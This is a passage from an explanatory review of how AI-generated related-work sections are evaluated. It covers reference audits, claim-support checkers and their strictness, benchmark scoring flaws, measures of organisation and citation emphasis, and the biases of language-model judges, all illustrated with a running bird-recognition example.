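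The audits cannot show who or what caused an error. Topaz's team lists paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes besides careless use of AI. Authors made reference errors long before language models existed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, but most of the suspicious entries were ordinary mistakes or valid variants. Software makes such mistakes too. İlter found a *Nature* feature credited to "Jo, A.", apparently because a program had mistaken the illustrator for the author and garbled the name.

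A lookup also cannot detect when an author misuses a real paper. A citation attached to the false claim that Dunn's filter "restores accuracy in cities" would pass, because every field of the reference would match the database.

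## Whether the source supports the sentence

To catch a false claim about a real paper, someone has to compare the sentence with the source. Readers agree with each other more when they judge one statement against its source than when they judge the faithfulness of a whole section, so testers split the draft into statements and check each one.

### Splitting, pairing and judging

The tester splits the text into short factual statements, pairs each one with the paper it cites, and decides whether that paper supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

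Splitting a sentence into its claims has a large effect on the result. The sample bird section begins by crediting Adler with the first neural network for bird species and adds that most later systems train on Brandt's collection. If a program checks this whole sentence against each cited paper, both checks fail, because neither paper covers the other half. Once the tester splits the sentence, Adler's half passes. Brandt's half still fails, even though it is true and every specialist knows it, because Brandt's paper predates those systems and so has no evidence about them.

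Teams pair text and sources differently. Docekal and colleagues have a language model extract statements, usually a sentence long or shorter. Xie and colleagues, and Şahinuç and colleagues, compare the whole citing sentence with each cited paper in turn. This method is simpler but penalises sentences that combine several sources.

### Strict and lenient checkers

Either an entailment model or a large language model can judge whether the source supports the sentence. Entailment models, which also produce Xie and colleagues' soft recall, are fairly small classifiers that return only the three probabilities. A large language model follows written instructions, and the tester can require it to quote the passage it relied on so that a person can check its judgment.

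These checkers differ greatly in strictness. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this job | 90% | 54% |
| Checker from the OpenScholar system | 50% | 92% |
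| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a common evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The DeBERTa model rejected three-quarters of the claims that the passage did support, but it ranks claims about as well as AttrScore does. Goo and colleagues computed how often three of the checkers score a supported claim above an unsupported one, and all three came out between 0.87 and 0.90. The checkers differ in how high a score they require to call a claim supported, and a tester who has some human-labelled examples can adjust that threshold.

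### How much of the source to read

The sentence to check, from the sample section, is "Dunn filters out traffic noise before recognition, which recovers half of the lost accuracy for three common species." Suppose Dunn's abstract says only that the team removed traffic noise with a filter and recovered half of the lost accuracy. The results section adds that the test covered three common species and that accuracy on them rose from 60% to 75%, compared with 90% in forests.

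| Statement | Against the abstract | Against the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn filters out traffic noise before recognition | Supported | Supported |
| The filter recovers half of the lost accuracy | Supported | Supported |
| The result is for three common species | Left open | Supported |

A checker that reads only the abstract has to mark the whole sentence as unsettled. If a less careful writer leaves out the species and claims that the filter "recovers half of the lost accuracy in cities", that sentence passes the same check, although the full paper shows that it is too broad. Checking only abstracts therefore penalises the writer who read the whole paper and reported its limits.

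In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge citations that human authors had made in computer-science papers. Every citation it accepted was correct, but it accepted only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when given abstracts and 36% to 38% when given full texts. Choi and colleagues attribute the rejections to GPT-4o's limited knowledge of the field, noting that small differences in terminology were enough to make it reject a good citation.

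When Docekal and colleagues gave their judge extracts instead of whole papers, it could not verify 45% of the statements in the published sections. The change affected the models' sections less, with the unverifiable share rising from 7% to 18% for GPT-4o-mini and from 4% to 8% for PRIMERA. Checking against extracts therefore penalizes human authors most.

Reading every source in full is slow and sometimes impossible. As a compromise, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, start with the abstract and open the paper only if the abstract doesn't settle the question. Their program settled 67% of claims from the abstract. For the rest, it fetched the paper, cut it into long chunks and gave the judge the two most similar to the claim. It found abstracts for 391 of 412 cited papers and full texts for 333, so this method could check about a fifth of sources only against an abstract,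 if at all.

The two-stage program labelled 86.7% of the test claims correctly, against 82.2% for GPT-4 with abstracts alone. That is a gain of about four claims, since the test set has only 91. The dataset is also a poor test of checking against full texts, because its labels appear to describe what the abstracts support. If a full paper supported a claim that its abstract left open, a checker that labelled the claim as supported would be marked wrong.

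Given only abstracts, GPT-5.4 marked 33% of the supported claims as lacking enough information, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and marked 34% of the unsettled claims as supported. Two testers who used the same drafts, abstracts and instructions but different judges could therefore publish quite different support rates.

### Four labels, and a low score for human authors

Docekal and colleagues use four labels. A statement is true if the sources and its own citation support it, true but wrongly cited if a different source supports it, false if a source contradicts it, and unverifiable if the sources are not enough to decide. To score thousands of sections, they used Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The model had to quote evidence from the target paper or the cited papers, explain its reasoning in at most two sentences, and then choose a label.

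| Section | True | Wrong citation | Unverifiable | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, writing from abstracts | 92.9% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, writing from full texts | 83.8% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| First sentence of each cited abstract, copied | 99.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Published section | 73.5% | 1.6% | 18.5% | 2.3% |

The rows fall short of 100% because the judge sometimes failed to produce a label.

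A high support rate is weak evidence that a related-work section is good, because the safest way to get one is to claim only what the abstracts contain. Copying the first sentence of every abstract gets the best score in the table but produces a useless related-work section.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini did worse when it had the full texts of the cited papers, which total about 36,600 words per section on average. Its share of wrong citations doubled, which suggests that it mixed up which paper a detail came from. But full texts also let a writer make more specific claims, which are harder for a judge to trace. Both probably contributed. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the drop is weak evidence about how current models handle long inputs.

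On the 408 statements that people had labelled, the judge's $F_1$ was 0.88 for "true", 0.64 for "false", 0.58 for "unverifiable" and only 0.23 for "wrong citation", so the rise in wrong citations is the least certain figure in the table. Its average over the four labels was 0.58, while the two students who did the first round of labelling scored 0.62 and 0.52. This comparison may favour the judge, because the final labels were based partly on another model's suggestions.

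The human labels also give only weak support to Docekal and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o-mini beats human authors on factual accuracy. In a random sample, people marked 82.8% of 116 GPT-4o-mini statements and 76.4% of 110 published ones as true. With samples of that size, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. People marked only three of the GPT-4o-mini statements and four of the published ones as false.

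The published sections differ from GPT-4o-mini's mostly in their unverifiable statements. Of the 23 in the published sections, only 10 had no basis in the sources, which is 8% of all 121 published statements. Another 6 came from conversion errors, and 7 lacked a citation, though in some of those cases the authors had cited the right source elsewhere in the paper. The team did not sort GPT-4o-mini's 20 unverifiable statements this way, so nobody can make the same correction to its score.

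These labels also give a rough estimate of how often human authors misrepresent their sources. Of the 110 random statements from published sections, four were false and one had the wrong citation, or about 5%. If all ten ungrounded statements were also misrepresentations, the rate would be about 14%. The sample comes from 40 papers in a mostly computer science collection, and other fields may differ. But it would be a mistake to judge a generated draft as if human authors never misrepresented their sources.

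### A benchmark with the opposite ranking

In RWGBench, the published sections come out far ahead. Xie and colleagues take each cited paper's abstract as the evidence and the sentence that cites it as the statement. A DeBERTa entailment model labels the pair, and the label becomes a number:

$$\text{claim support} = \frac{1}{|C_g|}\sum_{i} s_i,\qquad s_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{supported}\\ 0.5 & \text{neutral}\\ 0 & \text{contradicted}\end{cases}$$

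Here $C_g$ is the set of papers that the text cites. Published sections scored 0.866, while the 48 set-ups that supplied papers to the models scored between 0.47 and 0.69. A draft would score 0.5 if all its citations were neutral, or if its sources supported half its sentences and contradicted the other half. GPT-5.5 with a standard prompt scored close to that, at 0.528.

Several things could explain why this ranking is the reverse of Docekal and colleagues'. Half credit for neutral pairs is an obvious suspect, since it would hide the human authors' many unverifiable statements. It does help them, but not enough. The calculation is easy if unverifiable and wrongly cited statements count as neutral and unlabelled ones drop out. The published sections then score

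$$\frac{73.5 + 0.5\,(18.5 + 1.6)}{95.9} \approx 0.87$$

and GPT-4o-mini scores 0.96 when it writes from abstracts and 0.93 when it writes from full texts. The human sections rise to almost exactly the level in RWGBench, but they still come last of the three.

Reliance on abstracts cannot explain the reversal, because it puts human authors at a disadvantage. They had read the papers, whereas the models in RWGBench wrote from titles and abstracts, the same text that the checker used. A strict entailment model should also lower the human score. For that score to reach 0.866, at least 73% of the published sentences would have to follow from an abstract, but the DeBERTa model that Goo and colleagues tested accepted only 25% of supported claims. The two teams used different versions and texts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but 73% still looks far too high. Weaker models cannot explain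 the reversal either, since GPT-5.5 is much stronger than GPT-4o-mini.

The most likely explanation is that the team calculated the row for published sections differently or made an error in it. The topical relevance column supports this. Topical relevance is the average similarity between the target paper's abstract and the abstracts of the cited papers, so it depends only on which papers a section cites. In the oracle setting, GPT-5.5 cited 97% of the papers in the published sections and no others, and its topical relevance was 0.782. The published sections cite the same papers plus the missing 3%. Even if those extra papers had a similarity of 1, the published figure could not exceed about 0.81, but Xie and colleagues report 0.902.

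Whatever went wrong there may also have raised the claim-support figure, so 0.866 is not a sound target for a system. The team could settle this by running the published sections through the same code that scored the models. It could also score the published sentences against abstracts of unrelated papers. If the score stayed high, the calculation would be at fault.

The scores for the models seem more useful. In Xie and colleagues' human study, the draft with higher claim support won the readers' vote in all seven comparisons with a large gap in scores. By chance, that would happen once in 128 tries. Telling GPT-5.5 to stick closely to the evidence raised its score from 0.528 to 0.689, while giving it the authors' own reference list and the standard prompt raised it only to 0.554. Better sources appear to improve support only slightly unless the model also writes more carefully.

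### When every citation has to be right

Şahinuç and colleagues treat faithfulness as pass or fail because an average score can look good even when a draft contains a serious error. Their checker compares each citing sentence with the abstract and introduction of each paper it cites, which is the same material the writer had. It judges each pair of sentence and paper three times and takes the majority verdict. A draft passes only if every pair passes.

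OpenAI's o3-mini did best, but only 20% of its first drafts had every citation right, compared with 10% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Both models date from around the start of 2025 and are far behind those of late 2026. Feedback on the errors did not help much, and o3-mini failed more often after receiving it.

A 20% pass rate sounds terrible, but it is compatible with a fairly good rate per citation. The papers in this test cite 13.5 works on average. If each citation has the same chance $p$ of being right and the errors are independent, a whole draft is right with probability $p^{13.5}$, so

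$$p = 0.20^{1/13.5} \approx 0.89.$$

Llama's 10% pass rate corresponds to about 84% per citation. A gap of under five points per citation is enough to double the pass rate. Pass rates for sections of different lengths are not comparable, because at 89% per citation, a draft with 5 citations would pass about 55% of the time and one with 25 about 5% of the time. These figures are only illustrations. Errors probably cluster in a few bad drafts, and in that case the real rate per citation could be lower than 89%.

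The checker also makes mistakes. In a test on 50 items, half supported and half not, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 82% of the time. Suppose it rejects a share $f$ of supported sentences and accepts a share $a$ of unsupported ones. If the writer is right a share $t$ of the time, the checker passes

$$q = t(1-f) + (1-t)\,a$$

of all citations. An accuracy of 82% on a balanced test means that $f$ and $a$ add up to 0.36, but the team did not publish how the errors divide. The passing share $q$ has to be about 0.89 to match the 20% result.

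| Supported sentences rejected | Unsupported sentences accepted | Citations that are really right | Drafts that are really flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 82% | 7% |
| 5% | 31% | 90% | 25% |
| 10% | 26% | 98% | 77% |

So the same 20% could come from a writer with hardly any flawless drafts or from one with mostly flawless drafts. If the checker wrongly rejected 18% of good sentences and wrongly accepted 18% of bad ones, only 7% of even a perfect writer's drafts would pass. Since 20% of o3-mini's drafts passed, the checker must have wrongly rejected fewer than 18% of the good sentences in real drafts. This table is also an illustration, and the checker's accuracy could be anywhere from 69% to 90% because it was measured on only 50 items.

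The test items were also easier than real errors, because the team made unsupported examples by pairing sentences with the wrong papers. It is much easier to notice that a sentence about dialogue systems does not match a paper on image recognition than to notice that Dunn's result covers only three species.

When the team used a cheaper checker, Gemma 3, on a smaller set of papers, 40% of o3-mini's first drafts passed, compared with 90% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's rate was high partly because it cited less, with only half of its drafts covering all the supplied papers. A draft can't misrepresent a paper it omits, so a faithfulness score should be reported with a coverage score.

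The checker worked better when Şahinuç and colleagues used it to compare two drafts. Experts picked the more faithful draft in each pair, and the stricter checker agreed with them in 78% of 32 comparisons in language processing and 72% of 18 in computer vision. In language processing, three ready-made judge models agreed with the experts between 41% and 66% of the time. The samples are too small to rank the methods firmly. Comparisons are still safer than pass rates, because a consistent error in the checker affects both drafts.

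### Support rates for newer systems

Published rates of unsupported citations for newer models vary widely, mostly because the checkers differ. Goo and colleagues tested four open 2026 models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families. The models answered research questions from supplied passages, using the prompts of two literature-search systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. On the same answers, the most lenient checker found about 3% of citations unsupported and the strictest up to 18%. In a section with 25 citations, the lowest rate would mean at most one unsupported citation, and the highest would mean four or five.

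The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. On 300 cited sentences, any two of the three checkers mostly agreed about what was supported, but one accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that the other flagged. The list of suspect citations a tester gives an author therefore depends on which checker the tester used.

The error rates in the earlier table do not carry over to these answers, so they cannot be used to correct for strictness. The DeBERTa model rejected 75% of the supported claims in the labelled test. If it did the same here, it would have flagged at least three quarters of the citations, even if the passages supported every claim, but it flagged less than a fifth. The claims in the labelled test came from human experts, whereas these models probably stayed close to the wording of the passages they were given, which makes support easier to recognise.

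Goo and colleagues suggest fixing the catch rate in advance instead. The tester collects $n$ statements that people have labelled unsupported, has the checker score each one, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, the tester takes the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1) \times 0.9 \rceil$$

as the threshold and flags every new citation that scores the same or lower. With 99 labelled examples, that is the 90th score. The guarantee holds for any checker, although a bad one will also flag many sound citations. For the two search systems, the method flagged about 3% and 6% of citations, few enough for an author to read them all.

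The guarantee fails if the new errors are subtler than the labelled examples. Goo and colleagues set the threshold using random passages from the same paper, which are easy to recognise as wrong. On claims that people had judged unsupported by a relevant source, a threshold meant to catch 90% caught 37%. Someone therefore has to write or find labelled examples of subtler mistakes, like the exaggerated version of Dunn's result.

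Older commercial systems did worse. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that sources failed to support about 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search. Across seven models, between 50% and 90% of whole answers contained something unsupported. The figures again differ because the first is an average over statements, while the second counts an answer as a failure if any part of it is unsupported. The same review describes 2026 work by van Dort and Heuss on one cause. They found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separate from whether it drew the statement from that passage, so a neat citation is no sign that the model used the source.

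### Asking which paper belongs there

Choi and colleagues remove the citation from a sentence and have a language-model agent, CiteGuard, search for the paper that belongs there. If the agent finds the paper that the text cited, the citation was probably appropriate. CiteGuard can search titles, abstracts and full texts, look inside a particular paper, and request the sentences around the missing citation.

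On 130 excerpts from computer-science papers, each with one missing citation, CiteGuard with the model DeepSeek-R1 identified the paper originally cited 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. With GPT-4o it scored 45.1%, ten percentage points above an earlier agent that used the same model. With a third model, Kimi-K2, it found 60% of the citations in the computer-science set, but 55% in physics and mathematics and 28% in biomedicine.

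If people name a different paper three times in ten, a mismatch is weak evidence against the citation, because the authors may have chosen one of several good sources. At least two annotators therefore judged whether the agent's alternatives gave equal or better evidence for the sentence. Counting the alternatives that did as correct raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate to 71.6% for a single suggestion.

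A match is also weak evidence that the sentence is accurate. CiteGuard tests whether a paper is the natural one to cite, and an exaggerated claim can have a natural source. If a tester removed the citation from "a noise filter restores accuracy in cities", a good agent would search for noise filters in urban bird recognition, find Dunn's paper and put it back. If the sentence cited Evans instead, the method could catch the error. To catch the exaggeration, the tester still has to compare the sentence with what Dunn found.

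## Organisation, emphasis and positioning

A draft can cite the right papers, describe each one accurately and still be only a list. Here are two new drafts of the bird section.

> **List:** Adler built a neural network that identifies bird species from recordings. Brandt published a large collection of forest recordings. Costa found that accuracy falls from 90% in forests to 60% in cities. Dunn filtered out traffic noise and recovered half of the lost accuracy for three common species. Evans added noise to training recordings for speech recognition. We add traffic noise to forest recordings during training.
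>
> **Connected:** Systems that follow Adler's neural network and train on Brandt's forest recordings lose a third of their accuracy in cities, as Costa found. Dunn filters out traffic noise before recognition, which recovers half of the loss for three common species. Evans, working on speech, instead adds noise during training so that the recogniser learns to ignore it. We apply Evans's method to birds, so our recogniser needs no filter.

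Every sentence in the list is true, but only the connected draft states that Costa's finding is a problem for systems like Adler's, that Dunn offers one answer to it, and that the team took its method from Evans. Readers of the list have to work out these connections for themselves.

### Which papers appear together

In *Shallow Synthesis of Knowledge in GPT-Generated Texts*, Martin-Boyle, Tyagi and colleagues (2024) look for lists by drawing a graph. Every cited paper is a point, and a line joins two points if one sentence cites both papers. With $N$ papers and $E$ links, the density of the graph is the share of possible links that exist:

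$$D = \frac{2E}{N(N-1)}$$

The list above has no links, so its density is 0. In the connected draft, the first sentence links Adler, Brandt and Costa to one another and the second links Dunn to Evans. That makes 4 links out of a possible 10, or a density of 0.4.

The team took ten papers that won awards at the ACL conference in 2023 and gave GPT-4 each one without its related-work section, along with the abstracts of the cited papers. GPT-4 sorted the cited papers into themes and wrote a paragraph on each theme. For a second set of sections, one researcher rearranged the themes and edited the text, which took 40 minutes to 2.5 hours per section.

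| Average per section | Published | GPT-4 with human help | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 48.3 | 38.5 | 12.3 |
| Links per paper | 3.23 | 2.69 | 0.70 |
| Density | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Clustering (how often a paper's neighbours also link to each other) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

GPT-4's own sections differed significantly from the published ones on all four measures. The assisted sections did not, but ten papers are too few to show that assisted and published sections are equally good. The model dates from 2023, and award-winning papers are probably better organised than most.

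A link is weak evidence that the writer has connected two papers. If an author writes that many groups have studied birdsong and cites eleven papers, that sentence creates 55 links, more than the average published section has in total. The graph also misses any connection made across sentences. The original sample section contrasts Dunn's filter with the team's use of Evans's technique, but over two sentences, so its density is only 0.1. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call the graph a proxy and accept that even a dense graph may lack deeper integration.

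In the GRASP study, Haoming Li and Ouyang instead link papers that appear in the same paragraph. They compare each paper's neighbours with its neighbours in the published version, and separately compare the order of the papers. These comparisons are too lenient for short sections. The list would get full marks on both because it has the same five papers in one paragraph, in the same order as the sample section.

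### Summaries and connecting sentences

Xiangci Li and Ouyang had 27 researchers each rate eight GPT-4 drafts, and the results suggest that readers care about connections. The team used a classifier to label each sentence by its function. Summaries describe one or several papers, transitions and narrative sentences make general observations, and reflections relate earlier work to the target paper. The classifier also separates citations discussed in detail from those mentioned in passing.

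| | Published | Full version | Version without the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of one paper | 28% | 47% | 60% |
| Summaries of several papers | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| Transitions | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| Narrative sentences | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Reflections | 15% | 17% | 22% |
| Citations discussed in detail | 35% | 70% | 81% |

All eight versions summarised papers one at a time far more often than human authors did. The version without the plan of main ideas was the most list-like and lost most often to the full version.

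Li and Ouyang report a strong correlation between human preference and the integrative style, but they give only indirect evidence for it. Overall ratings correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.59 (Kendall's tau), and ROUGE-L correlated with the share of passing citations at 0.69. Both correlations are based on only eight versions. Two of those, one without the plan and one without the target paper's own text, came last on both ROUGE-L and passing citations, and excluding them lowers the 0.69 to about 0.41. The plan also came from the published section, so supplying it could have made the output both more similar to that section and better organised.

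The researchers' comments are more convincing. One praised a draft because "It is not just a list of contributions". Another found the descriptions accurate but not very relevant to the story, and the longest ones covered papers that were not central. Some wanted more comparison between the cited papers, and most of the positive comments mentioned organisation or flow. None of the researchers rated the published section, so the study shows what they liked in GPT-4's drafts but not how the drafts compare with human writing.

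### What each citation is for

In the list, every source is simply background. Xie and colleagues test for this with a classifier that gives each citation one or more of seven purposes: background, motivation, uses, extends, similarities, differences and future work. Citation frame alignment then compares how often each purpose occurs in the draft and in the published version:

$$F_k = \frac{\min(d_k,\,p_k)}{(d_k+p_k)/2}$$

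Here $d_k$ and $p_k$ are the numbers of citations with purpose $k$ in the draft and the published version, respectively. Alignment is the average of $F_k$ over the purposes that occur in either text.

Suppose the classifier labels Adler and Brandt in the sample section as background, Costa as motivation, Dunn as a difference and Evans as something the team uses. If it labels all five citations in the list as background, $F$ is 4/7 for background and 0 for the other three purposes, so alignment is 0.14. The measure therefore penalises the list, but it compares only the totals for each purpose. A draft that wrongly said the team used Dunn's filter and departed from Evans's technique would score 1.0.

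In the 2026 results, alignment ranged from 0.25 to 0.48 even when the systems received the authors' own reference lists. Published sections score 1.0 only because they are the standard for comparison. Better sources made little difference. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.363 with dense retrieval and 0.354 with the authors' list.

Repeated citations may explain part of the gap. Because the formula uses raw counts, a draft with the same mix of purposes as the authors but twice as many citations would score only 0.67. With the authors' list and the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 cited 45% of its papers more than once, compared with 6% in the published sections. The two prompts that stress evidence or the target paper cut this to 2% and 3%, and alignment rose to 0.46 and 0.48. These prompts may also have improved how the model used its sources. Comparing shares of citations instead of counts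 would separate the two effects.

Xie and colleagues highlight *DN-4DGS*, a paper for which GPT-5.5 cited every reference on the original list and still had an alignment of zero. A zero means the two texts share no citation purpose, so they can't both contain even one background citation. That is hard to believe of two sections citing the same ten or more papers, so an error in the classifier or the parsing seems at least as likely as a failure of writing.

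*GRASP* uses the same seven labels but checks them paper by paper, which is a better design because it would catch the draft that swapped Dunn and Evans. Its scores, which reach a perfect 1.00 for one label, are not reliable because the drafts' overlap with the published text is implausibly high. Its citation counts are also inconsistent, since the published sections in the test cite 8,467 papers but the tally of detailed and passing citations covers only 849.

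### The order of the content

Xie and colleagues also compare the order in which two sections cover their content. They split each section into blocks and use SciBERT to measure how similar each draft block is to each published block. Then they find the matching sequence with the highest total similarity $L$, much as ROUGE-L does with words. With $m$ blocks in the draft and $n$ in the published version, positioning structure similarity is

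$$\text{PSS} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The weakness is that SciBERT usually rates two passages from the same field as fairly similar, whatever their role. If every draft block had a similarity of 0.6 to every published block, and both sections had the same number of blocks, the score would be 0.6 whatever order the blocks were in. All 52 set-ups scored between 0.53 and 0.63. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.628 with no sources, equal to the best result in the oracle setting.

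In the team's human study, this score matched readers' views on positioning in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the readers largely agreed. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine. The count excludes drafts written without sources, and the team reports no human check of frame alignment.

### How much space each source gets

Experts in Xiangci Li and Ouyang's study complained when a minor paper got a long description. Şahinuç and colleagues measure how much space each source gets, which they call citation emphasis. They add up the length of the sentences that cite a source and any sentences without citations that directly follow in the same paragraph, then divide the total by the length of the section. A source passes if its share is within 25% of its share in the published version, and the draft's score is the proportion of sources that pass.

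The table applies this to the two drafts, counting words and using the original sample section as the published version.

| Source | Published share | Accepted range | List | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 28% | 21–35% | 17% | 34% |
| Brandt | 28% | 21–35% | 12% | 34% |
| Costa | 23% | 17–29% | 20% | 34% |
| Dunn | 24% | 18–30% | 24% | 49% |
| Evans | 24% | 18–30% | 27% | 66% |
| Sources in range | | | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

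The list scores 0.6 and the connected draft 0.4. A sentence that cites three papers counts in full for each of them, so discussing papers together raises all their shares. Evans's share in the list also includes the team's own last sentence, because it has no citation and follows hers.

In tests on ten papers, published in 2025, first drafts from GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 scored between 0.21 and 0.26. After four rounds of feedback they scored between 0.22 and 0.30, although the feedback could include which sources had too much or too little space. The tolerance is tight for minor sources. A source with 30 words in a 600-word section must get between 23 and 37 words in a draft of the same length, so a single 20-word sentence would fail.

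### One author's arrangement as the standard

Apart from the same-sentence graph, these automatic measures give higher scores to sections that resemble one author's choices. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the author's order and mix of purposes are not the only acceptable ones, and call frame alignment and block order diagnostics for comparing systems. That is a fair defence of the rankings, but they also treat the distance from 1.0 as evidence that models fall far short of human authors. The measures cannot show that without the score a second competent author would get, which the team did not measure. They could ask specialists to write new sections for a few of the test papers from the same sources.

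Şahinuç and colleagues have a stronger reply. They use the published section only as an example of one author's taste, so a tester can replace it with another user's preferences. A writing tool should do what its user asks, so if the user wants a quarter of the section on Dunn and gets one clause, the tool has failed. On this view, the first drafts' low emphasis scores mean little because the models had not been told the author's preferences, but the scores after feedback do count against them.

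Researchers who sort papers into themes face the same problem. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (2025) describes a program that sorted work on compressing language models into different categories from those in a human survey. The paper calls the program's categories "alternative yet valid", which is plausible, but the program's own developers made that judgment.

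Readers can also judge organisation without a published version. The rubric in *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) places reviews with "some weak connections between studies, but mostly summaries" one level above reviews with no connections. It also covers whether the review evaluates the studies and identifies a research gap. Readers can recognise a list of summaries without opening the sources, so judging organisation takes much less work than checking claims.

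### Whether the claimed difference is real

Şahinuç and colleagues use a language model to check whether a draft states the target paper's contribution or its place in the literature. Nearly every draft did, and all ten models in their wider test included such a statement in every round. But the prompt had told the models how to present the contribution, so this mostly shows that they can follow an instruction. A stricter check is whether each paragraph serves its purpose, for example whether a closing paragraph answers the points raised in earlier ones. On this check, Llama 3.3's first drafts averaged 0.59, while the other three models in the main test scored above 0.9.

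The combined positioning score picked the same draft as experts in 75% of 32 comparisons in language processing and 72% of 18 in computer vision. Ready-made judge models agreed with experts in 53% to 63% of the language processing comparisons and 28% to 50% of those in computer vision. The samples are small, and the team does not explain how it handled ties, which must have been common if most drafts had nearly perfect scores.

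Having more positioning statements does not make a section better. In Xiangci Li and Ouyang's study, the version without the plan had the largest share of sentences relating earlier work to the target paper, yet it lost to the full version most often. A positioning statement can also be false. A bird draft that ended "Unlike earlier work, ours tackles traffic noise" would pass the check even though Dunn had already tackled traffic noise.

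Testing the claim itself means comparing it with earlier papers. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that does this for each contribution a paper claims. It searches for similar work, then asks a language model to judge whether each paper it finds refutes the claim and to quote both papers as evidence. In the bird example, the claim about traffic noise would appear beside Dunn's description of the filter, and a person could check the match in a minute. But if the search missed Dunn's paper, the system would not refute the claim.

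Some claims describe a real contribution but overstate its novelty. In *RINI* (2026), a language model reads a claim and one earlier paper and judges how much novelty one could honestly claim. The lowest level is any contribution beyond repeating known work. Higher levels require more than ordinary adaptation to a new setting, then substantive novelty, and finally being first or best in the field. Using Evans's speech technique on birds would probably reach only the lowest level, so a draft that called it a breakthrough would be overclaiming. The judgement depends on which earlier paper the model sees.

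A difference from earlier work can be real and modestly stated but still not matter. The bird team's work differs from Dunn's because its recogniser needs no filter. The importance of this difference to people who count birds depends on whether the new method recovers more than half of the lost accuracy or works for more than three species. A tester has to read the team's results to find out.

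## Scores from a language model acting as judge

Most automatic checks cover one property of a draft, such as wording or citations. A tester who wants an overall judgment but cannot pay specialists to read the draft can ask a large language model for one.

### Setting up a judge

The tester writes a prompt that contains the draft, the question to answer and usually a rubric, which describes what each score means. For the bird section, a rubric might give 1 to a list of summaries, 3 to a section that groups related papers, and 5 to one that also explains how training with noise differs from Dunn's filter. The model then returns a score or, if given two drafts, chooses between them.

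Testers fill in this outline differently. Xie and colleagues ask for one score from 1 to 5 for how ready a section is for publication. They instruct the judge to consider coherence, organisation, fluency and academic style, and to ignore whether the citations are right, since other measures cover that. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes survey drafts. Its judge scores eleven qualities from 1 to 10, and a formula combines the scores. *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) uses Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging, and gives it a reference answer as well. Zhao and colleagues show the judge two drafts and ask it the same five questions that their experts answered.

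Scoring each text separately takes fewer model calls than comparing texts in pairs. For ten systems and 100 papers, scoring takes 1,000 calls, while comparing every pair takes 4,500, or 9,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But scores tend to bunch together. Yang and colleagues reran a popular rubric from AutoSurvey, an earlier survey-writing system, which scores coverage, structure and relevance from 1 to 5. Drafts from AutoSurvey and from their own system all got 5 on all three, so the scores did not distinguish the systems.

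A model can also give the same draft different scores on different runs, so testers often average several runs or take a majority vote. Yang and colleagues scored the same surveys repeatedly and found that their judge's scores varied by about 0.24% of the average when it returned only a number, and by about 1% when it also gave an explanation. They therefore asked only for a number. However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by giving every draft a 7. A majority vote can also make a consistent error more frequent. If a judge picks the worse of two drafts 60% of the time, the majority of three runs will pick it about 65% of the time.

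Judges are popular mainly because they are cheap. Beger and Henneking (2025) say they used judges to evaluate *Citegeist*, their tool for writing related-work sections from arXiv papers, because they lacked the resources for human annotators. A judge also needs no published version for comparison, can assess organisation directly, and can score a new system on the day it appears.

### Known biases

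Judges that compare two drafts often favour the one in a particular position. Beger and Henneking found this bias so strong that they stopped comparing drafts directly and instead asked for a separate score from 0 to 10 for each. Another remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order of the drafts, and count a win only if the same draft wins both times.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, according to earlier work that Şahinuç and colleagues cite. In literature reviews, this preference is hard to separate from a real difference in quality, because a longer review can cover more. Prometheus 2 gave AutoSurvey slightly higher marks for coverage than LiRA, which Go and colleagues attributed to length, since AutoSurvey's reviews averaged 50,000 tokens and LiRA's 22,000. But human experts who scored 15 snippets also rated AutoSurvey's coverage slightly higher, so the judge's marks may have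 been accurate. A clearer test would be to pad a draft with repetition and see whether its score rises.

A third worry is that a model may favour its own writing. Beger and Henneking used GPT-4o both to write sections and to score them, so they added two judges from other companies. The table shows average scores for 11 papers.

| Section written by | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Mistral Large as judge |
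|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 5.82 | 5.36 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o with a search tool | 7.64 | 4.18 | 8.00 |
| Citegeist, from the abstract | 7.55 | 6.91 | 8.27 |
| Citegeist, from the full paper | 7.64 | 6.91 | 8.64 |
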